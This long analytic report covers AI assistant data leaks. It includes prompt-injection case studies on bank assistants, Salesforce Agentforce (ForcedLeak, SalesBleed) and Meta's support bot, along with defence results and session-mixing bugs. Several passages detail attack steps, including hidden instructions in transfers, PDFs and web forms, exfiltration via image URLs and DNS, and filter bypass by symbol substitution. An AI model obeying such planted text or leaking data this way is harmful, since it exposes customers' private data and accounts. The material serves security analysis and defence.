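Sixteen tasks cover only a little of what customers ask a bank, so Alizadeh and colleagues wrote 32 more with the help of language models, on topics such as cards, loans, security alerts and complaints. They ran all 48 on GPT-4o and found an attack success rate of about 15% for most types of task.

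As the tasks became more varied, the attack's average success rate against GPT-4o rose from 7.8% of scenarios with 16 tasks to 11.4% with 48. The drop from 20% to 15% does not show that the attack became weaker, because the 20% describes six models and the 15% describes only GPT-4o, one of the most robust of the six.

Attacks worked best when the customer wanted account information or a change to their profile or security settings, and less well when they wanted to make a payment or review their spending. The researchers argue that a planted request to look up a detail and pass it on resembles the first group of tasks, so the model is more likely to treat it as part of the job. The scoring may also have contributed. Under the rule published for a later set of attacks, a leak counts if the private detail appears in the agent's output or logs, so a normal answer to a customer who asks for her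 balance could count as a leak. If the main test used the same rule, some of the recorded leaks may have been details shown only to the customer.

### Four defences in the small test and the large one

The researchers tested four defences that come with AgentDojo, again on GPT-4o. A detector, a small separate model, scanned the tools' output and stopped the agent if it found an attack. Another defence repeated the customer's request after every tool call. A tool filter had the model choose the tools it needed for the task and use only those. Finally, delimiters marked where a tool's output began and ended, and the model was told to ignore any instructions between them. The figures are percentages.

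| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack (16 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded (16 tasks) | Tasks completed without an attack (48 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 7.8 | 81.2 | 11.4 |
| Detector | 43.8 | 0 | 47.9 | 1.5 |
| Repeated request | 25.0 | 0 | 79.1 | 7.3 |
| Tool filter | 50.0 | 3.1 | 83.3 | 1.0 |
| Delimiters | 78.8 | 7.0 | 73.1 | 10.3 |

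The detector and the repeated request each stopped every attack in the small test, but both missed some in the large test, for different reasons.

The detector's zero may have been luck. If an attack has a 1.5% chance of getting past it, and the scenarios are independent, 64 scenarios in a row will produce no success about 38% of the time:

(1 − 0.015)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.38

The detector probably worked about equally well in both tests. Its main drawback is that it also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks.

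Luck probably doesn't explain why no attacks succeeded against the repeated-request defence in the small test. At the later success rate of 7.3%, the chance of no successes in 64 scenarios is under 1%. But the agent with this defence completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks in the small test, and an agent that fails at most tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too. The large test includes the original 16 tasks, and the agent completed about 38 of 48 overall. Even if it completed all 32 new tasks, it must have completed at least six of the original ones, up from four in the small test. Something besides the number of tasks probably changed, so the zero from the small test deserves little weight.

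The tool filter had the best result in the large test, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and no loss of usefulness. It gives the agent only the tools that the customer's task needs, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. If a customer asks when her card expires, the agent works without the email tool, and the planted text can't make it send an email. The filter doesn't protect against an attack that uses a tool the customer's task also needs.

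All six models are now old, and the most resistant models of 2026 would probably leak much less in these scenarios. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on current models from every leading developer. Its tasks are long office assignments, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

### A transfer of one or two cents

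A European bank's real assistant has since proved vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The security company Blue41, an initiative of the DistriNet research unit at KU Leuven in Belgium, tested the assistant for the bank and described the test in 2026 without naming the bank.

The testers sent a target customer €0.01 or €0.02 (the company gives both figures) with instructions in the transfer's description field. The customer then asked the assistant to show recent transactions. The assistant fetched them, the model processed the description along with the rest of the data, and its answer contained a phishing message posing as a request from the bank to log in again. The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone and had no other contact with the customer.

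The message appeared inside the bank's app, written by the assistant. Banks teach customers to distrust emails and texts that ask them to log in, but usually not to distrust the app. The assistant can also mention real payments, which can make a fake request more convincing than one from a stranger.

The bank's filters missed the planted text. According to Blue41, they easily caught a crude version of the attack, but the careful version looked much like ordinary transaction data and became harmful only when the model read it while producing an answer. This fits the results from the fictitious bank, where the detector could catch nearly all attacks only by also blocking a lot of legitimate work.

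Blue41 showed that one transfer could make this assistant show a phishing message to a customer. In a real attack, the customer would still have to type a password or code where the attacker could collect it. Blue41 did not report any data leaving the bank or any real customer falling for such a message, and it did not say how many attempts the testers needed. It also infers that the weakness exists at other financial institutions and that assistants with more tools would allow worse attacks. Both inferences are reasonable, but a test of one bank can't establish them.

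Blue41 also sells a product that monitors how AI assistants behave, and it argues that companies need such monitoring because filters are not enough. It reports no measurement of how well monitoring would have caught this attack. The repair relied on simpler steps. Blue41 and the bank discussed showing the model fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links and monitoring for unusual answers, then confirmed together that the bank's changes had fixed the problem.

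### A second bank

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) is better evidence that the problem is not limited to one bank. The company's researchers were trying out the new assistant at the bank their company uses when they found that the chat window rendered HTML from the assistant's answers. HTML can carry a script, and the bank did not restrict where scripts could come from, so a script in the chat window could act with the customer's login.

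An attacker could get a script into someone else's chat because a customer's transactions contain text that other people wrote. The bank had at first thought that a script could affect only the attacker's own session, much as mldangelo had argued about Eurostar's chatbot.

The researchers first hid instructions in a PDF invoice, in white text on a white page. When a user uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, a script ran that fetched the user's email address from the bank's systems and sent it to an outside server. According to the researchers, the only limit on what else the script could do was the extra login step that the bank requires for some actions.

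The researchers then tried bank transfers. European payment references hold at most 140 characters and exclude the symbols that HTML needs, which should make them safe. The researchers split their text across two one-cent transfers and wrote the forbidden symbols in a substitute form. An ordinary program would have displayed the references unchanged, but the assistant converted the substitutes back into the forbidden symbols.

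The transfer version is the weaker demonstration because, in their recording, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the assistant. They did this to avoid sending many suspicious payments through a live banking system. The PDF version worked without this repetition. Both tests used only the researchers' own account. The researchers reported the flaw on July 13, 2026, and two days later the bank had changed the chat window to show HTML as plain text.

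### ForcedLeak

At both banks, the data at risk belonged to the person using the assistant. In September 2025, the security company Noma published an attack that reached other people's records through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted Noma's full report on a security forum.

The attack starts with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts an enquiry form on a company's website and saves each enquiry as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Anyone can fill in the form. The attack then takes six steps:

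1. The attacker submits an enquiry with instructions in the description field, which holds 42,000 characters. The name, company and email fields hold 80 at most.
2. Salesforce saves the enquiry among the company's other records, where it can sit for weeks.
3. An employee asks the agent to look at the enquiry and answer the person's questions.
4. The agent reads the description, treats the instructions as part of the job and looks up the email addresses of the company's other leads.
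5. The agent ends its answer with an image whose web address contains those email addresses.
6. The employee's screen tries to load the image. This sends the whole web address to the attacker's server, which records it.

The employee doesn't have to click anything. A web address can include extra text after the file name, and the server receives that text even if the picture doesn't exist.

Salesforce had a defence against this, a content security policy, which is a list of domains the browser may load images from. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, so the browser would load images from Noma's server. The list also included the general domain of Amazon's cloud service, where many unrelated companies run their systems, so the expired domain may not have been the only weak entry.

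Noma had first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make, and it answered, although the question had nothing to do with customer records. An agent that refused unrelated requests might have ignored some of the planted text, but it would still have had a plausible reason to look up leads, because handling them was its job.

Noma showed that email addresses reached its server, but in a setup where Noma itself had switched on the form. It also lists sales plans, internal messages and connected systems as possible losses but describes no test of these. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 on the standard ten-point scale. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had used the flaw to steal data, and there is no public evidence of a theft.

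### Salesforce's fix and the leaks that followed

Noma reported ForcedLeak on July 28, 2025. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and on September 8 began enforcing a rule called Trusted URLs. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the rule blocks any outside web address that an agent writes or calls unless an administrator has approved it. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs" (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*).

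The fix has two parts. The content security policy limits what the page can load in the browser after the agent has written its answer. Trusted URLs also limits what the agent may write. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, calls the case a "classic lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Salesforce removed one way to send data out, but its agents still read strangers' enquiries and had access to other people's records.

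That August, Salesforce had also made its agents ask a person before taking certain actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* lists password resets, order cancellations and changes to a customer's contact details among them, and gives prompt injection as the reason. This helps protect against text planted to take over an account, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agents did not have to ask before showing an image in an answer.

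In April 2026 Capsule Security reported further attacks, this time through forms on both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, another platform for building agents. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes public lead forms as one entry point, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) notes that both companies issued patches. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce had fixed "the specific scenario described" and now required a person's approval by default when an agent acts by email. It also reports that Capsule found Microsoft's earlier patch for Copilot Studio had not fully stopped data from leaking.

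In September 2026 Zenity Labs published another set of Agentforce flaws, called SalesBleed. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, an article on a Japanese security site, that the attack again began in the Web-to-Lead form and needed no click. The attack could also make the agent post phishing messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. Salesforce has fixed these flaws too.

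*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data in SalesBleed leaked through the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the domain in DNS to find the site's address, and that lookup normally reaches a server the domain's owner controls. In a DNS leak, the attacker gets stolen data written into the domain name and reads it from the lookup. This can work even if the computer never opens the website.

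Within a year of the ForcedLeak fix, two more sets of flaws had come to light that could be exploited by planting text in the same kind of form. Each repair addressed a route by which data could leave, but an agent with access to customer records still read the text that strangers submitted.

### Whose data, who triggers the attack and how it leaves

The three main cases share a mechanism but put different people at risk.

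| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Blue41 | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | A simulated bank agent | A real bank's assistant | A real platform, in the researchers' own setup |
| Where the text sat | Files and transactions | The description of a tiny transfer | An enquiry form on a website |
| Who triggered the attack | The customer, with an ordinary task | The customer, by asking for recent transactions | An employee, by asking about an enquiry |
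| Whose data was at risk | The same customer's | The same customer's | Other people's, from the company's records |
| How data could leave | An email from the agent | The customer answers a fake login request (not tested) | The web address of an image |
| What the test showed | Leaks in about 20% of scenarios | A phishing message in the bank's app | Email addresses on an outside server |

Tighter access would have helped most with ForcedLeak. If the agent could have read only the enquiry it was working on, the planted text could have made it send out only that enquiry, which the attacker had written. The company's other leads would have been safe even with the expired domain still on the list.

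The same restriction would not protect a bank customer in this way, because Calder's assistant needs Ines's transactions to answer her, and those transactions are what the attacker wants. But it limits each attack to one victim. To get the balances of 1,000 Calder customers, a stranger would have to send 1,000 transfers and wait for each customer to ask the right kind of question. In ForcedLeak, one form and one employee could expose many people, none of whom had used the agent or could have noticed anything odd.

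### Blocking the ways out

An operator that can't be sure the model will ignore hidden instructions can still try to stop confidential data from leaking, but it needs to block each route separately.

| Way out | Where it occurred | Does a person have to act? | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email or other message from the agent | Alizadeh and colleagues | No | No email tool, a fixed list of recipients, or a person's approval |
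| An image that loads by itself | ForcedLeak | No | A check on every web address in the answer, and a browser policy |
| A fake request from the bank | Blue41 | Yes, the customer responds | No links or login requests in the assistant's answers |
| A script in the chat window | Positive Security | No | Showing the answer as plain text |
| A domain name lookup | SalesBleed | No | Limits on which names the agent's systems may look up |
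| The reference on an outgoing payment | None of these tests | Only if the bank asks for approval | Approval that shows the customer the full reference |

Checking web addresses is the most developed of these methods. Salesforce's administrators keep a list of approved addresses and decide what kinds of content may load from each, according to Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*. Its newer Agentforce Coworker removes web addresses by default, according to *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, checks where each address came from. Its software keeps an address if the user typed it, a trusted tool returned it, or it belongs to a trusted domain. If an address appears nowhere in the conversation or the tools' output, the model must have generated it, and the software can remove it. A less careful check might miss the image address in ForcedLeak,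 because most of it came from the attacker's enquiry and only the stolen data was new.

An approved list also needs upkeep. The list that failed in ForcedLeak was presumably correct when Salesforce wrote it, but it became unsafe because a domain on it expired. A list is also unsafe if it includes a service where anyone can rent a server or create a form, since an attacker can receive the data there.

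Asking a person to approve an action can prevent a leak only if that person can see what data the action will send. Suppose Calder's assistant prepares a one-penny payment and asks Ines to confirm the amount and the payee. She might agree without knowing that the payment reference contains her balance. If the bank also shows her the reference, she could notice. Frequent requests make approval less reliable, since people who approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests. Salesforce warned its customers that its agents would ask for confirmation more often.

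Phishing is the hardest to block because the assistant doesn't have to send any data. A false message that gives a phone number instead of a link will pass a check on web addresses. Blue41 therefore also recommends keeping text away from the model when a task doesn't require it. Calder's assistant can tell Ines her balance without reading any payment references. In Blue41's test, though, the customer asked to see recent transactions, and the answer would normally include their descriptions.

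## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant to send password resets to their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, told regulators that up to 20,225 people were affected. The attackers asked directly rather than planting hidden instructions, and once they had reset an account's password, they could log in and read its data without asking the assistant for it.

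### From launch to shutdown

Meta was already using AI to help people recover their accounts in 2025. It reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the US and Canada.

Meta launched the Meta AI support assistant on March 19, 2026. Meta (2026) said the assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and would later be able to do the same on Instagram. The company had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. On its product page, Meta lists changing a user's contact information among the assistant's functions.

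The abuse began about four weeks after the launch. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, which gave attackers about six weeks. They may have had longer, since Telegram messages cited in Tangermann's *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) suggest that the flaw had existed for several months. Both accounts could be right if an earlier version of the recovery tool had the same flaw.

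According to Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on May 31. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also said they had taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* brought the story to a wider public on June 1 and added the cosmetics chain Sephora to the list of victims.

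Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled every outstanding reset link the flaw had produced. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said publicly that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued a day later. Some of these may have involved accounts that attackers had already entered, since cancelling unused links doesn't log anyone out. That wouldn't explain any new password resets, and the public evidence doesn't show whether there were any.

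### Who is in the count of 20,225

Meta notified state authorities on June 5. Maine's listing gives a total of 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine, and the Nebraska letter gives 37 in Nebraska. At the combined rate for these two states, there would be roughly 6,700 victims across the US, so the total probably includes people in other countries. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 67 people.

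this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes the total as "at least" 20,225, but Meta's explanation points the other way. The company counted users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of those people may have been the real owners using the tool as intended. SecurityWeek reports that the same caution applies to the total.

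The count leaves out users who had two-factor authentication, even if an attacker reset their password. It also leaves out people who had written to a hijacked account, although their messages were in it. Meta notified the affected users on June 19, almost three weeks after the discovery, according to Maine's listing.

### The missing check

A hijacking took four steps, as Krebs on Security describes them from a video that the attackers released:

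1. The attacker connected through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and chose a location near the account owner's home.
2. The attacker started a password reset for the owner's account and opened a chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker gave the assistant a new email address and asked it to link the address to the account.
4. The system sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker used it to set a new password.

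Meta describes a reset link rather than a code, but the fault is the same. The system should have compared the new address with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Let E(a) be the set of email addresses on file for account a, and let e be the address that the person in the chat supplies. The system should send the link only if

e ∈ E(a)

The one-time code shows only that the person in the chat can read mail sent to e, which an attacker can always do with their own address. The code is good evidence that the person owns the account if e is already on file, but without a check for that, it is no evidence of ownership. The attacker's apparent location was also weak evidence, because anyone can use a VPN.

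This mistake is easier to make in account recovery than in Calder Bank's balance lookup, where Ines has already logged in. Someone who has lost a password has no session, so the system must identify them another way. Meta's system relied on an email address without checking that the address belonged to the account.

Comparing the addresses would have stopped these attacks, but it would also turn away owners who have lost access to their old email. Instagram users have had trouble finding another way to prove who they are, and 404 Media reports that people with stolen accounts said they couldn't reach a human for help. A tool that accepted a new address would have solved this problem for real owners, but it would have been safe only if it required some other proof of identity.

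### What two-factor authentication changed

Two-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account's owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

Some early reports contradict this. Quartz reported that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, and Tangermann gave a similar account. Meta's version is more likely to be right, because the attackers themselves said their method had failed on every account with a second factor, and they had no obvious reason to play down what they could do. The reporters may have confused the code sent to the attacker's new email address with the code that a protected account requires at login.

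Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could still request password resets for protected accounts, so an owner's password could change unexpectedly even if nobody got in. Krebs on Security says that codes sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

The second factor helped because the attackers couldn't replace it in the same chat. If the assistant had also let them register a new phone number without a check, they could have received that code too.

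### What a hijacker could reach

Meta lists the personal information that attackers could have found in an account:

- email address and phone number
- date of birth
- posts, photos, videos and stories
- direct messages
- a history of the account's activity
- profile information, such as the biography and photo
- connected accounts and linked services

Meta said it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed," which leaves open whether the attackers read anything. An attacker who wanted only to sell a short account name might have ignored the owner's messages, while one who wanted to blackmail the owner would have read them first. Meta's records may be of limited help, because an intruder who logs in with a valid password and opens a conversation is doing what the owner does every day.

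Hijackers can also use an account to deceive other people. In 2024, 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta about a sharp rise in account takeovers on Facebook and Instagram. The National Association of Attorneys General explains that scammers read private messages, pose as the owner and try to defraud the owner's contacts. A message from a friend's real account is more convincing than one from a stranger, especially if the hijacker has used earlier messages to write it.

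### Reading a record and changing an account

The medical clerk in the red-teaming competition could leak only what its lookup tool returned. An attacker who wanted 50 patients' records had to get the clerk to make 50 lookups. Meta's support assistant gave the attacker the account owner's access by helping to change the password, so it didn't have to disclose any data itself.

The difference would be just as large at Calder. Suppose a stranger persuades the bank's assistant to act on Tom Reeve's account.

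| What the assistant does | What the stranger gets | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| States Tom's balance | One figure | One answer |
| Lists Tom's recent payments | The payments in that list | One answer |
| Changes Tom's postal address | His letters, and perhaps a new card | Until somebody corrects the address |
| Moves Tom's login to the stranger's email and phone | Everything Tom can see or do in the app | Until the bank restores his login |

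Changing an account's login also bypasses most of the defences that work against other leaks. A filter on the assistant's answers would find nothing, because the answer might say only that a code is on its way. Blocking suspicious web addresses wouldn't help, because the attacker logs in normally and gets the data through the ordinary app. Asking for confirmation in the chat would be useless, because the attacker would be the one confirming. The request would have to go to the account's owner, through an email address or phone number that was on file before the chat began.

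Companies can look for signs of a takeover afterwards. In its March announcement, Meta said that one of its newer AI systems had prevented a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The attackers' VPN would have hidden the new location. Meta hasn't said whether that system was monitoring the hijacked accounts.

Meta made every potentially affected user pass a security check before they could get back into their account, and told them to choose a new password. A company can reverse changes to an account, but if anyone read the user's private messages before these steps, Meta can't undo that.

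### Did the model or the software fail?

Press reports mostly blamed the chatbot. 404 Media's headline says that hackers "simply asked" for access, and this week in security wrote that they had "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot. On June 9, four days after Meta's letter, Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) still focused on the AI's role. Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" left the email address unchecked.

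In each of these explanations, nobody verified the address, but the fixes would be different. If the attackers tricked the model, a more robust one might have refused them. But it would have made little difference if the model correctly passed on a request that other software should have rejected.

The available evidence supports Meta on this point. The request in the attackers' video was short and polite, and used no false system message, imitated reasoning or other trick from the red-teaming competition. The attackers asked for the kind of help the tool was meant to give. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. Training on the instruction hierarchy wouldn't obviously have helped, because a request to recover an account doesn't conflict with the instructions of an account recovery tool.

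A genuine owner with a new email address could have typed exactly the same words. Bayes' rule shows how much the model could learn from them:

odds(owner | request) = odds(owner) × P(request | owner) / P(request | attacker)

If owners and attackers are equally likely to write the request, the fraction equals 1, and reading the request doesn't change the odds. A more suspicious model would then turn away owners as well as attackers. Software can tell them apart in a single step by comparing the new address with the one on file.

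The model would have mattered more if Meta had relied on it to make that comparison. A better model would then have skipped it less often, but attackers could have kept trying on a huge number of accounts.

Meta's explanation still deserves some caution, because the company wrote it for regulators and has not published the code or any record of the tool calls. Its claim that the tool worked also depends on what it counts as the tool. Meta says in the same letter that disabling the AI tool removed the faulty code path from use, so the two were closely connected.

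Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots can be persuaded and tricked, just like human support staff. The earlier experiments support his general point, but these attackers don't seem to have needed much persuasion. They could have exploited the same flaw through a human clerk whose software sent reset links to any address, or through an ordinary web form. The assistant did make the flaw easier to exploit at scale, because it was always available and answered within seconds.

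Willison traces the error to Meta's earlier decision to let a support chatbot carry out the entire recovery process. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told CPO Magazine that the case shows why authorisation (determining what somebody may do) is a harder problem for AI agents than authentication (establishing who they are). Meta's system did neither properly, and like Hardy's confused deputy, it used its own wide permissions on behalf of someone who had none.

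I think the software failed and Meta made the failure much more serious by giving the assistant access to password resets before the check worked. A working check would have prevented the hijackings even with a model that agreed to every request, while a more robust model would probably have prevented few of them.

### What has happened since

In its June letter, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. Meta has continued to move support to AI. On August 4, Lieberman (2026) announced in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* that another assistant had become the main support channel for developers who build on Meta's services. It is intended to help them solve technical problems and meet compliance requirements, which is less risky than recovering accounts.

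No lawsuit or fine over the hijackings appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest regulatory action came from Canada, where the privacy commissioner had been discussing account recovery with Meta since February 2025. Complaints kept rising, and the commissioner opened an investigation on April 28, 2026. That was 11 days after the first known abuse of the support tool but more than a month before Meta says it discovered the flaw, so the hijackings can't have been the reason for the investigation.

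Canada's privacy commissioner published Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026) on December 3. The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports that the letter followed 60 complaints from people who had lost access to their accounts. Some Facebook users said that hackers seemed to have entered their accounts, which were then shut down, and that they couldn't reach a human at Meta.

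Meta agreed to make the recovery process for hacked accounts easier to find in Canada, and to require only the necessary personal information and steps when somebody appeals a disabled account. It has six months to meet its commitments, and the commissioner has paused the investigation in the meantime. Meta admits no wrongdoing. The investigation concerned whether users could see their data, challenge its accuracy and learn about Meta's practices. Its stated scope did not include how Meta checks that the person recovering an account is its owner.

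## Crossed sessions and exposed chat transcripts

A customer's data can reach a stranger without a request like the one Meta's attackers had to make for a password reset. The software around an assistant sometimes delivers one person's data to another, and operators sometimes leave chat transcripts where outsiders can read them. A more robust model would not prevent either kind of leak, because neither requires anyone to persuade the model to do anything.

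### ChatGPT in March 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of another person's chats. They may also have seen the first message of that person's new conversation if both were using ChatGPT at about the same time. OpenAI said that week that the same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, March 20.

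The details were a name, an email address, a payment address, and a card's type, expiry date and last four digits. Another subscriber could see them by opening the page for managing a subscription. Some confirmation emails, which held only the card type and last four digits, also went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached somebody else, but it published no count.

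ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. The servers reached Redis through a pool of connections that all users shared. Each connection returned replies in the order of the requests, and the server gave the first waiting reply to whoever was using the connection. The table shows what could go wrong if Tom Reeve and Ines Duarte both used such a service.

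| Step | What the server does | Replies waiting on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests Tom's details | None yet |
| 2 | Cancels Tom's request before collecting the reply | Tom's details |
| 3 | Reuses the connection and requests Ines's details | Tom's details, then Ines's |
| 4 | Takes the first reply and shows it to Ines | Ines's details |

The server is now one reply behind, so the next user of that connection could receive Ines's details.

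Usually the leftover reply was the wrong kind of data and caused an error. But Tom's details had the same format as Ines's, so the server accepted them. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that connects programs to Redis. The risk rose sharply at 1 a.m. that Monday, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which can also catch mix-ups with other causes. In September 2026, Check Point described another flaw in ChatGPT's separation between accounts, which has since been patched. Unlike the library bug, that flaw required planted instructions (Divya, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*).

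### Sage Copilot

Sage, which sells accounting software to businesses, had a similar problem in January 2025 with Sage Copilot, an assistant then in early access. Landymore's *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records* cites The Register, whose source said that a customer had asked for a list of recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts along with their own. The customer reported it, and Sage took the assistant offline for several hours.

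Sage called this a "minor issue" and said the assistant had shown "unrelated business information to a very small number of customers" but had not exposed any invoices. Both accounts could be true if the assistant listed details of other companies' transactions without showing the invoices themselves. The Register's source was anonymous, and Sage had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. Sage also described only how many customers saw the information, not how many businesses it belonged to, and one customer could have seen data from dozens of companies.

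Sage gave no technical cause. The customer had asked an ordinary question, and a model can't list a stranger's recent transactions unless some software has put them in its input. A lookup that didn't filter by customer, or a search index or cache that customers shared, would explain the report better than Landymore's view that such mishaps are a symptom of how hard AI models are to control.

### Telling a leak from an invention

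Sage confirmed that something had gone wrong, but in other cases an operator has only a customer's report. Such a report doesn't prove a leak, because language models also make up realistic names, orders and amounts. If Calder's assistant tells Ines about a payment by a Daniel Marsh whose card ends in 4471, she can't tell whether he is a real person or the model made him up.

The bank can start by checking the details against its own records, but a single match proves little. If a bank has N customers and an invented detail takes one of D equally likely values, the expected number of customers who match it by chance is

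N / D

With 100,000 customers and 10,000 possible card endings, about ten customers will have a card ending in 4471. If one customer in 10,000 is called Daniel Marsh, the expected number who match both the name and the ending by chance is 0.001. A record with both details is therefore strong evidence of a leak. Calder's staff should make this check, because Ines would have to look for a stranger's private information to do it herself.

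An assistant's output can match a real record without showing where the assistant got the data. In August 2026, Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, summarised real emails for its user, Claire Vo, after she had disconnected it from Google. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of failures involving AI, Instinct had kept copies of the emails for later searching. The newest copy reportedly dated from before the disconnection. A newer email would have suggested that Instinct still had access to Vo's Gmail account. The episode raised a question about how long an assistant should keep data, but it doesn't show that one user's emails reached another user.

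An operator needs its server logs to find the source of a leak. A retrieval trace, for example, lists the entries the software fetched for a question and the account each came from. With that trace and a log of the model's full input, the operator can tell apart possible causes that look identical on the customer's screen.

| Explanation | Do the details match a real record? | Where do they appear in the logs? |
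|---|---|---|
| The software fetched another customer's record | Yes, somebody else's | In the model's input for this customer |
| The assistant used the customer's own old data | Yes, the customer's own | In the model's input for this customer |
| The server delivered another customer's answer | Yes, somebody else's | In the other customer's session |
| The model repeated text from its training | Possibly | In the answer only |
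| The model invented the details | Only by chance | In the answer only |

The third row is easy to miss because the input for Ines's question will contain nothing suspicious even if the server sends Tom's answer to her phone. The investigator therefore has to compare what the model wrote for Ines with what the server sent her.

The assistant's own explanation should not be treated as evidence, whether it admits a leak or denies one. The model has no access to the bank's logs unless somebody has given it a tool for reading them. If Ines asks whether it has just shown her another customer's payment, it may apologise for a serious privacy breach, but an accusation makes an apology likely whether or not a leak happened.

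### How ordinary code mixes customers up

A simpler fault than ChatGPT's can also cross two sessions, such as keeping the current customer's number in a variable that all requests share. Ines's request sets the variable to 1001 and waits a fraction of a second for the database. Meanwhile, Tom's request sets it to 1002. When the server resumes Ines's request, it reads 1002 and fetches Tom's balance.

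This mistake can also defeat an authorisation check. If the check reads the customer number from the same variable, it compares 1002 with 1002 and allows the lookup. A developer who tests the assistant with one request at a time will never see the fault, because it appears only when two requests overlap.

Caches fail in a different way. A cache files each answer under a key and returns the stored answer when the same key comes up again. If q is the question and the key is just

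key = q

then the first customer to ask "What is my balance?" fills the cache for everybody else who asks. Adding the customer number u from the login fixes this:

key = (u, q)

Some caches for language models match questions by meaning, so one user could receive another's answer even if they word their questions differently. A shared cache is safe for questions about opening hours, which are the same for everyone, so the risk of sharing it can go unnoticed until the assistant begins answering questions about accounts.

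A single query without a customer filter can expose every customer's records when they share a data store. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) describes this fault in tl;dv, an AI tool that joins video calls to record and summarise them. Anyone with a free account could query the meeting records of every customer. A researcher who writes as BobDaHacker counted 181,874 records belonging to 84,312 users.

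The tl;dv records held each meeting's time, the organiser's email address and the code for joining the call, but not the recordings or transcripts. About 1,000 of the meetings were in progress at any moment. BobDaHacker used the codes to enter two calls, one with more than 150 participants. According to Heaton, tl;dv received a report of the flaw in January 2026 and had still not fixed it in July. Getting the records took only a database query, whereas deliberate extraction from an agent's memory involves questioning a model.

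### The Sears chatbot records

Even if the assistant always retrieves the right customer's data, its transcripts need their own protection. Fowler (2026), in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, found three databases of customer conversations that anyone could open without a password. All the files Fowler sampled referred to Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company. Many came from its AI assistant, Samantha, which books appointments and answers customers by chat and phone.

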